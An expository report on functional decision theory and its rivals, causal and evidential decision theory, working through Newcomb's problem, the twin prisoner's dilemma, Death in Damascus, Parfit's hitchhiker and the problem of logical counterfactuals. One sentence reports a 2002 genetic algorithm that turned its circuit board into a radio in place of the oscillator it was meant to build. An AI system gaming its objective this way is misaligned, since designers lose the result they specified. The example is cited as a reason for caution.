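# Functional decision theory as an agent's top-level decision process

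## What it means for one decision theory to make all of an agent's choices

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given its beliefs and wants. Since the 1970s, the main dispute in the field has been between causal decision theory (CDT), which ranks acts by what they would cause, and evidential decision theory (EDT), which ranks them by what the agent should expect on learning that it had done them. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a third candidate, functional decision theory (FDT), in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An agent that follows FDT treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function, its decision function, which takes beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. It picks the output for which the world would be best, taking into account every place in that world where something computes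 the function.

Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a single rule that needs no special adjustment for each new problem. That claim could be wrong because the rule chooses badly, or because it doesn't determine a choice until someone supplies parts that the theory leaves unspecified.

### Expected utility

All three theories start from the same sum. The agent lists the acts open to it and the outcomes that might follow, and gives each outcome a number, its utility, for how much it wants that outcome. For each act it multiplies the utility of every outcome by the probability of that outcome under the act, adds up the products, and takes the act with the highest total. Yudkowsky and Soares, who borrow the form from a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, write the total as

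EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) · U(oⱼ)

where a is an act from a finite set, x is what the agent has observed so far, the oⱼ are the possible outcomes and U is the utility function. The hooked arrow is where the theories part. P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability that o comes about in the hypothetical for a, a hypothetical being the picture of the world that an agent builds in order to evaluate one option. The agent will do only one of the acts, so most of these pictures describe things that never happen, and the formula contains no instructions for drawing them. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, draw the consequence: maximizing expected utility does not determine the best act until one adds a method for building the hypotheticals.

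How an agent evaluates an act depends on the kind of hypothetical it uses. Suppose an agent can take a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learned that it took the $1, we would suspect it had a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. But if the agent took the $1 with circumstances as they are, it would be $99 poorer than if it had taken the $100. EDT evaluates acts in the first way, using conditional probability, so P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of o given that the agent observed x and did a. CDT and FDT use the second kind of hypothetical, but differ over what the agent should hold fixed while it imagines acting otherwise.

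### Newcomb's problem and the twin

In everyday cases the three theories agree. They disagree when something in the world correlates with the agent's choice without being an effect of it, as in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor, who forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast, has already prepared the boxes and left. She put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B, and 99% of her past predictions were right. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Dollars stand for utility here and in the other examples.

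The second problem is a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. Two agents sit in separate rooms, with no way to communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. Mutual cooperation pays each of them $1,000,000 and mutual defection $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem in another dress, and a single table of payoffs does indeed serve for both:

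| | Box B is full / the twin cooperates | Box B is empty / the twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box / cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes / defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that follows CDT reasons that its act cannot change what is already in box B. If p is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, or p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever p is. The same calculation favours defection against a twin, with p as the probability that the twin cooperates. Because the predictor can anticipate this reasoning, CDT agents tend to find box B empty and leave with $1,000. A pair of CDT twins both defect and also leave with $1,000 each.

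An EDT agent considers what it should expect if it learned that it had one-boxed, which is a 99% chance of a full box, or an expected $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 here, apparently by mistake, since they give the correct figure for FDT.) If it learned that it had two-boxed, it should expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. So it one-boxes, and it cooperates with its twin for the same kind of reason.

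An FDT agent acts the same way and arrives at the same two figures, but its method is closer to CDT's. When a CDT agent imagines acting differently, it changes its own physical act and whatever the act causes, and holds everything else fixed. An FDT agent changes the output of its decision function and whatever depends on that output. The twin computes the same function, so if the function returns "defect", both of them defect. The predictor has an accurate model of the agent, so if the function returns "two-box", she has probably left box B empty.

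Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. It holds between two processes that compute the same function, so that both would differ if the function's output did. They give the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows it too, although no signal passes between them. Mere correlation is weaker. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a different one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. An EDT agent does not distinguish subjunctive dependence from mere correlation, whereas an FDT agent does, even though the two behave identically in Newcomb's problem. Ordinary causation is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator displays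 would have written something else if the output had been different.

An FDT agent has to imagine its decision function returning different outputs. But a function that returns "one-box" on a given input does so by logical necessity, so an agent that imagines it returning "two-box" is imagining something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. The same difficulty applies to the wider family of "logical" decision theories. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* states their shared principle: "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm."

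### Three readings of one equation

Each theory has an equation that selects the act with the highest expected utility, and the equations differ in the kind of hypothetical they use to calculate it. Whether such an equation can make an agent's choices depends on how one reads it. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish three readings when they introduce the equation for EDT, and repeat them for CDT.

A decision theory can be a constraint on belief. This reading goes back to the philosopher James Joyce, who proved in 1999 that any agent whose conditional preferences and beliefs satisfy certain axioms will want to maximize expected utility. His theorem leaves open how the agent should assign probabilities when it imagines taking an action, and EDT, CDT and FDT are rival proposals for how to do so. In Newcomb's problem, CDT requires the agent to give "box B is full" the same probability whether it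 imagines taking one box or two. An agent could meet that requirement and never choose, because the constraint only determines which belief states are permitted, and no act follows from having a permitted one.

The equation can also be read as advice on how to build hypotheticals. It then covers what the agent's model of the world should contain and how to turn that model into a separate picture for each act. For EDT the model is a probability distribution. CDT adds a graph of causes, and FDT's graph must also show other kinds of dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the resulting hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper. This advice goes well beyond a constraint, but an agent can follow all of it without acting on the results. Someone can carefully work out the expected value of two job offers and then go with her gut.

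Or the equation can be an algorithm. Take the beliefs and observations as input, compute the expected utility of each act, and carry out the act with the highest value. A person could in principle follow these steps scrupulously, Yudkowsky and Soares write, or a programmer could build them into a machine. Their own comparisons of the theories depend on this reading. They invent three agents, Eve, Carl and Fiona, who do exactly what the equations for EDT, CDT and FDT return, and they supply each with a model of the problem and work out the result. Only under this reading does something go in and an act come out, and so only here does it make sense to ask whether the theory chooses for the agent. (One may also hold that FDT is the right standard for judging choices without wanting anybody to compute it, which is a separate dispute.)

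### Top-level procedures

In this report, an agent's *top-level procedure* is the rule that produces all of the agent's choices and that no other rule in the agent selects, overrides or tunes. Decision theorists have no settled term for this. An algorithm can be part of an agent without being its top-level procedure, just as a chess program on a phone picks moves but doesn't run the phone.

FDT makes all of an agent's choices only if no other rule selects it, overrides it or tunes it. Suppose an agent uses FDT when it believes a predictor is present and CDT otherwise. The rule that selects between the two theories is then the top-level one. If an agent follows FDT but never hands over more than $500, the spending limit overrides FDT whenever the two conflict. Tuning is harder to spot. An agent might keep several models of the world and use a second rule to decide which of them to feed into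 the FDT calculation, based on the act that will result. That second rule does part of the choosing, even though it doesn't interfere with the calculation itself.

A decision theory can make all of an agent's choices while relying on the agent's eyes and memory for evidence, as any decision theory does. When an agent sees rain and changes its plans, its decision theory still makes the choice. The definition also concerns only rules in the agent. If a programmer chooses to install FDT in a machine, FDT can still be the machine's top-level rule once the machine runs.

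### Underspecified choices

A top-level decision theory is of little use if it does not determine what the agent does. A choice is *underspecified* when the theory and its stated inputs yield no act, several acts, or an act that depends on something the theory does not fix.

In a well-known example, a CDT agent's deliberation does not settle on an act. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the "Death in Damascus" problem, Death predicts people perfectly and goes each day to wherever the people in his appointment book will be. An agent meets Death in Damascus and learns that he is coming for it tomorrow. Survival is worth $1,000,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. Let s be the agent's confidence that it will stay, which is also its confidence that Death will be in Damascus. A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of what it does now, so it values staying at (1 − s) × $1,000,000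 and fleeing at s × $1,000,000 − $1,000. If the agent is sure that it will stay, fleeing looks better by $999,000. Once it notices that it is going to flee, staying looks better by $1,001,000. The formula gives an answer for any fixed belief, but the agent has to revise that belief once it notices the answer.

The two values are equal when s is 50.05%, so at that point the agent has no reason to prefer either city. Yudkowsky and Soares list four ways to end the deliberation. The agent can remain deluded about its own plans, keep updating until Death arrives, give up after some number of rounds, or settle at the balance point using a pseudorandom source, as Joyce recommends. The CDT equation alone doesn't determine which of these to use, so the agent's designer has to choose.

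An FDT agent avoids the loop because, in its hypotheticals, Death is in whichever city the agent chooses. It therefore stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000. If the journey were free, however, the two cities would be exactly equal in value, and the agent would need a tie-breaker from outside the theory, such as alphabetical order or a coin flip. This is the mildest form of underspecification, since the agent is indifferent between the two acts by its own standards.

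In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent's choice can depend on an input that EDT does not fix, namely the agent's prior beliefs about what it will choose. If the agent is certain that it will two-box, the expected utility of one-boxing is undefined, because it is conditional on an event of probability zero. The EDT equation drops such acts from the comparison, so the agent two-boxes. Another EDT agent, certain that it will one-box, does so for the same reason. People with different evidence about the weather should dress differently, so it is not generally a flaw for acts to vary with beliefs. In this case, though, both agents are right about themselves, so no evidence about their own conduct would correct either of them. Yudkowsky and Soares observe, citing Wolfgang Spohn, that a suitably extreme prior can make an EDT agent do anything at all.

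### Why anyone wants a single rule

An agent could instead keep several decision theories and use whichever suits the occasion. Yudkowsky and Soares open their paper with an argument about this arrangement. EDT agents end up richer than CDT agents in Newcomb's problem, but CDT agents do better in other problems. In one of these, an agent hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to its house. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. She sends the agent a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these conditions holds: the house is sound and the agent will pay on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and the agent will not pay.

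An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying would prove that the house is sound, while CDT and FDT agents refuse. Paying does not affect whether the house has termites. If the probability of termites is t, every agent faces an expected loss of t × $1,000,000 from them. An agent disposed to pay loses a further $1,000 with probability 1 − t, because it gets the letter whenever the house is sound.

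An agent that followed EDT in Newcomb's problem and CDT after receiving the letter would therefore do better over the two problems than an agent that always followed one theory. Yudkowsky and Soares take this to cast doubt on both as theories of rationality. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, also thinks that neither theory gets every case right, but he holds that Newcomb cases support CDT and that other examples, due to Arif Ahmed, support EDT. This disagreement is a reason to be careful with the word "better". Yudkowsky and Soares measure by the average utility that agents end up with, and defenders of CDT usually reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards people for being irrational.

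Someone who gives that reply can still accept the weaker claim that something in the switching agent has to determine which theory to use each time, and that this is its top-level procedure, with CDT and EDT as tools. The procedure would have to distinguish a predictor's forecast, which depends on what the agent will do, from a termite infestation, which does not. FDT is an attempt to build that distinction into the rule for choosing, so that no separate switch is needed. The switching argument gives a reason to look for such a rule, but it doesn't show that one exists or that anyone could specify it completely.

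Soares and Fallenstein want a single rule to guide the design of intelligent machines. They ask for a procedure that takes a description of any environment and an agent within it, and identifies the best act available to that agent. Nobody could run such a procedure, but it would be an ideal for practical systems to approximate and a standard for judging their shortcuts. They think testing alone is not enough, because a capable system will meet situations its programmers never imagined. They cite a 2002 experiment in which a genetic algorithm, set to evolve an oscillating circuit, instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. They also would not rely on the system to correct its own decision theory, since an agent that begins with a flawed one may not reason its way to a sound one.

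Bensinger describes a less ambitious aim for this research in *Comment on decision theory*. He explains that MIRI worked on decision theory to clear up confusions about counterfactuals, coordination and related matters, not to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". He regards these confusions as holes in the current understanding of good reasoning. An incomplete theory can be very useful for clearing them up, but it is less useful as the ideal that Soares and Fallenstein describe, because each gap leaves part of the decision to the designer's judgment.

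FDT leaves at least one of its inputs underspecified, as its own proponents acknowledge. The agent needs a dependence graph, which shows which facts would change with the output of its decision function. In Newcomb's problem, if the graph shows the predictor's forecast changing with that output, one-boxing comes out ahead, by $990,000 to $11,000. Without that link, two-boxing comes out ahead by $1,000, as it does for CDT, even though the rule, the payoffs and the predictor's record are the same. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem of working out these dependencies from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. Soares and Fallenstein had earlier called both CDT and updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, "underspecified" because nobody has a general method for constructing the graph that either one needs. They also take the sets of available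 acts and possible observations as given.

An agent that uses FDT as its top-level decision process would have to get all of these from somewhere. Which parts of a choice does the FDT rule settle by itself, and which does it settle only after something else supplies the answer?

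## The FDT procedure step by step

Yudkowsky and Soares put the whole of FDT into one equation:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a))

The agent starts with its beliefs P, its dependence graph G and its observations x. For each act a, it imagines that its decision function returns a on exactly those inputs, and calculates its expected utility in that case. It then performs the act with the highest expected utility. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) write the same rule as a sum over possible states of the world and summarize it as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." They add that FDT still recommends acts, not algorithms. The agent imagines different outputs only to work out what each act is worth.

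### What the symbols stand for

P is a probability distribution over variables, each of which stands for something the agent may be unsure about. Some are ordinary facts, such as whether a box is full. An FDT agent also needs variables for the outputs of mathematical functions. It would have one for 6288 + 1048, with most of the probability on 7336, and one for the output of FDT itself. P also includes a variable V for the utility of the outcome, so the utility function is not a separate input, and P changes if the agent's wants change.

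G is the dependence graph. Its nodes are the variables in P, and an arrow from one node to another means a change in the first would change the second. Statistics alone don't determine the arrows. Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and that the predictor looks only at eye color. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this draws no arrow from its decision function to the prediction, and takes both boxes. If the predictor instead models the agent's reasoning, the arrow belongs in the graph. An agent that is unsure which graph is right needs a list of candidates and a probability for each. It can then calculate the expected utility of an act under each candidate and weight the results by those probabilities.

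A is the set of acts open to the agent, and "argmax" means the act for which the quantity that follows is greatest.

The operator "do" comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed the graphical treatment of causation. To carry out do(Z = z), the agent sets the variable Z to the value z, follows the arrows that lead out of Z, and recalculates every variable it reaches. It leaves the rest of the model alone. CDT uses the same operator in its own equation:

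CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

The CDT and FDT equations differ in two places. A CDT agent intervenes on ACT, a variable for what its body does, while an FDT agent intervenes on a variable for what its function returns. FDT's equation also omits the condition OBS = x, which restricts a CDT agent to possibilities that fit what it has seen. In FDT's equation, x appears only in the name of the variable the agent intervenes on.

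Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a more powerful operator than "do", one that would take any logical sentence and return the agent's beliefs about what would be the case if that sentence were true. For example, it could give the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define such an operator, so they require the graph G as an input and use "do" only to follow its arrows.

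### A model that contains its own procedure

"FDT" appears twice in FDT's equation, on the left as the calculation and inside the brackets as the name of a variable in the agent's model. Underlining a symbol means writing its current value into the name, so if x is 3, then Zx̲ is the name Z3. The variable's name therefore depends on the model that contains it.

The agent can run FDT without already knowing its output, because no step looks up the variable's actual value. The agent sets the variable to "one-box" and calculates the result, does the same for "two-box", and compares the two. The probabilities that P gave these values beforehand don't matter, because "do" overwrites them. An FDT agent that is certain it will two-box can therefore still evaluate one-boxing, whereas an EDT agent with the same certainty cannot, as the previous section described.

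The other worry is about size. If the variable's name includes a full description of P, and P contains the variable, then the description has to contain itself, apparently without end. A program that needs its own source code faces the same difficulty, which the mathematician Stephen Kleene solved with what is now called his second recursion theorem. For any computable procedure that takes the text of a program and some further input, the theorem guarantees that some program carries out that procedure on its own text and the further input. Moschovakis, in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, remarks that Kleene stated and proved it in two lines of a short note from 1938.

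The trick is to use one piece of text twice, as instructions and as data. The course notes *The Recursion Theorem* illustrate it with the English instruction "Print out two copies of the following, the second one in quotes:", followed by the same words in quotation marks. Anyone who obeys will write out the entire text, including the quotation, even though no part of the text contains a copy of the whole. Programmers call a program that prints its own text in this way a quine. Once a program has rebuilt its own text, it can use that text in any other calculation. An FDT agent can construct the name of its own variable in the same way, so Yudkowsky and Soares are right to call the self-reference harmless. This gives the agent a correct name for its function, but it still depends on G for the arrows that lead out of that variable.

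No arrows can lead into the variable, because FDT(P, G, x) is a fixed function and nothing in the world can change what it returns on given inputs. Levinstein and Soares show the effect of this with Murder Lesion, a problem from Joyce. An agent has a gun aimed at a despot. The agent's utility is 10 for killing him, -30 for missing him, and 0 for holding fire. One person in five has a brain lesion that gives people the nerve to shoot but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss, while 10% of the others shoot and always hit.

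An FDT agent can't draw an arrow from the lesion to its function, so it needs to know how the two together produce the act. The story leaves this out, though it gives a CDT agent enough to draw an arrow from the lesion to its act and start calculating. Levinstein and Soares therefore call the case underspecified for FDT. They fill the gap by supposing that a hard-wired habit determines the act with probability y, and that the agent otherwise does what FDT returns. Shooting is then worth (1 − y) × (0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10), or 2 − 2y, so the agent shoots if FDT has any control at all. They accept that filling the gap differently could make a different act correct. So a description complete enough for CDT may not determine the graph that FDT needs.

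### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the variable for the function's output has one arrow to the act and another to the prediction, which determines whether box B is full. The act and the contents of the box together determine V. Another variable represents whether the predictor is accurate, which she is with probability 0.99.

Fiona, the FDT agent, first sets the output to "one-box", which makes her act one-boxing. The prediction becomes "one-box" if the predictor is accurate and "two-box" if not, so the box is full with probability 0.99. She then sets the output to "two-box", and the probability becomes 0.01. The expected utilities are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as for an EDT agent, so Fiona takes one box.

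Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that if Fiona can follow her own reasoning, she should take both boxes, because she is almost certain that she will one-box and so about 99% sure that the box is full. She still one-boxes, because she doesn't use this belief when she evaluates two-boxing. Instead, she sets the output of her function to "two-box" and follows the arrow to the prediction, which makes the box probably empty in her hypothetical. She doesn't believe that a signal travels back in time from her act to the predictor, but she refuses to imagine her act changing while an accurate forecast of it stays the same.

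### When the box is transparent

In Gary Drescher's version of the problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see whether box B contains the million before it chooses. The predictor filled box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing both boxes full*.

The wording of that condition matters. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) considers a predictor who forecasts whether the agent will one-box. An agent could make every such forecast wrong by resolving to one-box if and only if the million is missing. In a causal graph, the act and the prediction would then depend on each other, and the "do" operator can't handle such a cycle. Forecasting how the agent would respond to a full box avoids the problem, because the forecast is about the agent's rule for responding,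 not its eventual act.

Suppose the box is full. Carl, who follows CDT, discards every possibility in which it is empty. Taking both boxes would then give him $1,001,000 and taking one would give him $1,000,000, so he takes both. Eve, who follows EDT, does the same. The predictor can foresee this, so they will nearly always face an empty box instead.

Fiona has a separate variable for each thing she might see. FDT(P̲, G̲, full) is her function's output when the box is full, and FDT(P̲, G̲, empty) is its output when the box is empty. The prediction depends on the first variable. The prediction also determines what she will see, and therefore which variable controls her act. When Fiona sees a full box, she intervenes on FDT(P̲, G̲, full) and leaves the other variable unchanged. Let q be the probability she gives to two-boxing if the box is empty.

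| Output on seeing a full box | Predictor is right (99%) | Predictor is wrong (1%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Box B is full and she takes it alone: $1,000,000 | Box B is empty: $1,000 × q | $990,000 + $10q |
| Two-box | Box B is empty: $1,000 × q | Box B is full and she takes both: $1,001,000 | $10,010 + $990q |

One-boxing has a higher expected payoff than two-boxing for every value of q, by $979,990 − $980q. Fiona can see both the $1,000 and the million, but she leaves the $1,000 because in her hypothetical for "two-box" she would most likely have seen an empty box.

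Yudkowsky and Soares print the second total as "$110,00 + q · $990". The first term must be a slip, since 0.01 × $1,001,000 is $10,010, but it doesn't affect the choice. MacDermott and colleagues consider an agent that binds itself in advance to one-box if box B is full, but remains free to take the $1,000 if it isn't. They put its expected winnings at $990,010, against $11,000 for an agent that always two-boxes. These figures match the table's totals when q is 1.

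And 1 is the right value for q, as Fiona finds if she runs the equation again with "empty" in place of "full". She now intervenes on FDT(P̲, G̲, empty). No arrow leads from there to the prediction, so the chance of an empty box is the same in both hypotheticals, and two-boxing gains her $1,000 whenever the box is empty. But when she faces a full box, q is simply one of her beliefs, and the equation doesn't require it to be correct. Here the choice comes out the same anyway. (Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses a whole policy, and so settles both responses at once, but they set it aside in their paper.)

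### How FDT uses an observation

An agent that never discards possibilities might seem unable to learn from its eyes. An everyday case shows why it can. Suppose an agent looks out of the window, sees rain and wonders whether to take an umbrella. It intervenes on its function's output for the observation "rain". That output can't affect whether it rains, and it makes no difference on dry days, when a different output controls the act. Let r be the prior probability of rain, u(a) the expected utility of act a in the rain, and c the expected utility of a dry day. The value of the output a is then

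r × u(a) + (1 − r) × c

Only u(a) varies from one act to another, so the agent picks the act that is best in the rain, just as if it had discarded the dry possibilities.

The argument requires two conditions. The agent's output must not affect whether the agent makes the observation, and the output must not matter in cases where the agent doesn't make it. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) uses a formal version of these conditions to define what it means for an agent to observe an event. By that definition, the agent in the transparent problem does not observe the contents of the box, because the first condition fails. The agent sees the contents accurately, but they depend on what it would do on seeing them. In such cases, it matters whether an agent conditions on what it sees or switches to another variable.

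In the original paper, Yudkowsky and Soares's expression for the transparent problem includes the condition OBS = full, apparently left over from CDT's equation, but their calculation ignores it. If Fiona did apply the condition, she would consider only the cases in which the box is full, leaving $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,001,000 for two-boxing. MacDermott and colleagues describe a variant of FDT that does condition on observations, and it takes both boxes in this problem. They also find that a version of CDT takes only one box if it chooses its rule for responding to observations and doesn't condition on them. So FDT one-boxes here because it doesn't condition on the observation, not because of its wider notion of dependence. That wider notion is essential for cooperating with a twin in the prisoner's dilemma, where the same version of CDT still defects.

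### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares use a problem from Derek Parfit to make this behaviour look less strange. An agent that values its life at $1,000,000 is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take it to the city if it will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't enforce the deal, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents see nothing to gain by paying. If they foresee that they won't pay, they can't honestly promise to, and the driver will most likely leave them in the desert.

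An FDT agent pays the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "precisely equivalent" to one-boxing when both boxes are transparent and full. The driver rescues the agent if she predicts that it will pay $1,000 in the city, just as the predictor fills box B if she predicts that the agent will leave $1,000 behind.

The hitchhiker problem matches the transparent problem only for an agent that would take the $1,000 from beside an empty box, as an FDT agent would. With a free ride counted as $0, an agent whose function returns "pay" in the city has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of being left to die, for an expected loss of $10,990. If the function returns "don't pay", the agent has a 1% chance of a free ride and a 99% chance of death, for an expected loss of $990,000. Paying is better by $979,010, the same margin as in the transparent problem when q is 1. Adding $1,001,000 to each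 of the hitchhiker's outcomes gives the payoffs of the transparent problem. The match depends on what the agent would do with an empty box because an agent facing one can still decide to leave the $1,000, whereas a hitchhiker left in the desert has no decision to make.

Some philosophers would nevertheless pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect the framing is responsible. The money on the table stands out in one story, and death in the desert stands out in the other. Failing to pay the driver also betrays someone who saved the agent's life. They doubt that intuitions so sensitive to presentation count for much. Gratitude could be a good reason to treat the cases differently in real life, but here the dollar figures represent everything the agent cares about, so they already include any value it places on gratitude.

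### What the equation takes as given

Levinstein and Soares point out that FDT's output is determined once it has a graph, a utility function and a probability distribution. This is true of the examples above, where Yudkowsky and Soares supply all three along with a short list of acts. The equation also relies on a rule for ties and a time to stop, but has no symbol for either. An FDT agent in Damascus would need a rule for ties if the journey to Aleppo were free, and an agent that takes time to calculate needs to know when to act. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that an agent with a variable for each of its beliefs could not realistically maximize over all possible acts. The table leaves out x, which the agent gets from its senses.

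| What FDT needs | What it consists of | Who supplies it in the worked examples | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, P | Probabilities for all the variables, and the utilities that V takes | Yudkowsky and Soares, from the description of the problem | The size of every expected utility |
| Dependence graph, G | Arrows showing what would change with the function's output | Yudkowsky and Soares, who draw it for each problem | Whether one-boxing or two-boxing wins |
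| List of acts, A | The options to compare | The problem, which names two | An act that is not on the list can't be chosen |
| Rule for ties | A way to pick among equally good acts | Nobody, since no ties arise | Which of the tied acts the agent does, and whether a twin with a different rule would match it |
| Time to stop | A limit on how long to calculate | Nobody, since the calculation takes no time | Whether the agent acts before the opportunity has passed |

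## Where the logical counterfactuals come from

When Fiona evaluates two-boxing, she supposes something impossible, because her decision function returns "one-box" by logical necessity. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a *counterpossible*. A *logical counterfactual* is a claim about what would be true if a mathematical or computational fact were different. An FDT agent needs such claims because it has to compare at least two outputs, and its function returns only one of them.

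### Why the usual account of "if" doesn't help

The standard account of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970, relies on possible worlds. "If I had left earlier, I would have caught the train" is true if I catch the train in the worlds most like ours among those where I left earlier. When the "if" part is impossible, there are no such worlds to provide a counterexample, so the account makes the conditional true whatever follows the "then". If Fiona's function can't return "two-box", then "if it returned 'two-box', box B would be empty" and "if it returned 'two-box', box B would be full" are both true, so she can't use such conditionals to rank her options.

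Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, raises a similar problem in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). To prove that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one and accepts whatever follows, including a contradiction. But anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If Fiona reasoned this way, she would conclude that two-boxing leads to an empty box, a full box, and a box with a round square in it.

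He also doubts that an agent's probabilities would stay coherent under such a supposition. While Fiona supposes that her function returns a different output, she should presumably stay certain of elementary arithmetic. But arithmetic determines what the function returns, so she would be certain of some premises and certain that one of their consequences is false, which ordinary probability theory rules out. Joyce's theorem, which Yudkowsky and Soares want to adapt to FDT, assumes that suppositions keep the agent's probabilities coherent.

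Schwarz also asks whether an agent that imagines a different output in one problem may hold its outputs in other problems fixed. If it may not, an FDT agent might choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in another problem. In her calculation with transparent boxes, Fiona assumed that she could hold them fixed. When she changed her output for a full box, she left her output for an empty box alone, because her graph had no arrow between the two.

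### The missing operator

Yudkowsky and Soares consider one way to avoid the impossibility. Instead of asking "What if my function returned something else?", the agent could ask "What if I used a different function?" It would work out how well it would do with each function on a list, then copy the best one. But in Newcomb's problem, the predictor has modelled the function the agent really uses, which does the searching and is not on the list. If the agent imagines changing only itself, the prediction stays the same and two-boxing looks better. To make the prediction change too, the agent has to imagine everyone who predicts the searching function predicting as if it behaved like the one on the list, which is again an impossible supposition.

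They call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians have no trouble reasoning about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. An FDT agent also needs only a narrow range of counterpossibles, such as how a predictor's forecast would change, and people handle those fairly well. The comparison with mathematicians is limited, though, because a mathematician doesn't know whether the conjecture is true, while an FDT agent may already know what its function returns and still need a hypothetical for each of the other outputs.

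Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a more powerful operator, which they call "true". With it, an agent could suppose that its function returns "two-box" and work out for itself that the forecast would change. Defining "true" would require a general account of counterpossible reasoning, which nobody has, so they ask for the graph G and use "do" instead.

This avoids the problem that anything follows from a falsehood, because "do" never derives consequences from the impossible sentence. Similarly, if someone types 9000 over a spreadsheet cell that holds 6288 + 1048, only the cells that refer to it change, and no contradiction spreads. But whoever wrote the formulas decided which cells would change, just as whoever draws G has already decided what would be different if the function returned something else.

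Instead of a graph, the agent can take as input a map that assigns each policy a probability distribution over possible histories. A policy is a full plan that assigns an act to every observation. The agent then picks the policy with the best expected result. CDT can use a map of the same form, provided that any history compatible with two policies has the same probability under both.

In the transparent-box problem, the history "box B is empty and the agent takes both" is compatible with both the policy "one-box if box B is full, two-box if it is empty" and the policy "always two-box". Its probability is 1% under the first policy and 99% under the second, so FDT's map breaks the restriction. This is exactly how the theories differ, but the agent still needs a way to get those two probabilities.

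A related rule needs only a single belief, expressed as a set of probability distributions, from which it derives the counterfactual for each policy. Such a belief is easier to reconcile with learning from experience. The rule agrees with FDT when the agent faces the same problem often enough, provided nothing depends on what the agent would do in a situation of probability zero. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor fails that condition, because a two-boxer never sees a full box, yet how it would respond to one determines what it sees. The condition holds if the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake.

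### What an experiment could find out

MacDermott and colleagues ask how an agent could get the information that FDT needs. They use *mechanised* causal graphs, in which every ordinary variable has a partner, its mechanism, that determines how the variable responds to the things that influence it. The mechanism of the agent's decision is its decision rule, written D̃. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on this rule. They define FDT as choosing the rule d̃ with the highest value of

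E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

When an agent faces a twin with the same source code, FDT differs from the version of CDT that chooses rules, because "changing my rule" can then mean two things. An engineer could alter the program on one machine, leaving the twin unchanged. Or one could imagine the source code producing different behaviour wherever it runs, so that the twin changes too. FDT needs the second meaning, called an intervention on a logical variable.

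The theories also require different data. An EDT agent can learn what it needs by watching similar agents and recording what they see, what they do and how they fare. A CDT agent needs something like a randomized trial, in which an experimenter assigns acts at random and no predictor can foresee the assignment. If the CDT agent chooses rules, the experimenter can assign rules at random. An FDT agent would need a trial in which the same program returns "cooperate" in one group and "defect" in the other on exactly the same input. No experimenter can run that trial, although she can load different programs into two machines. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent could find out what it needs to know. They think an answer would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

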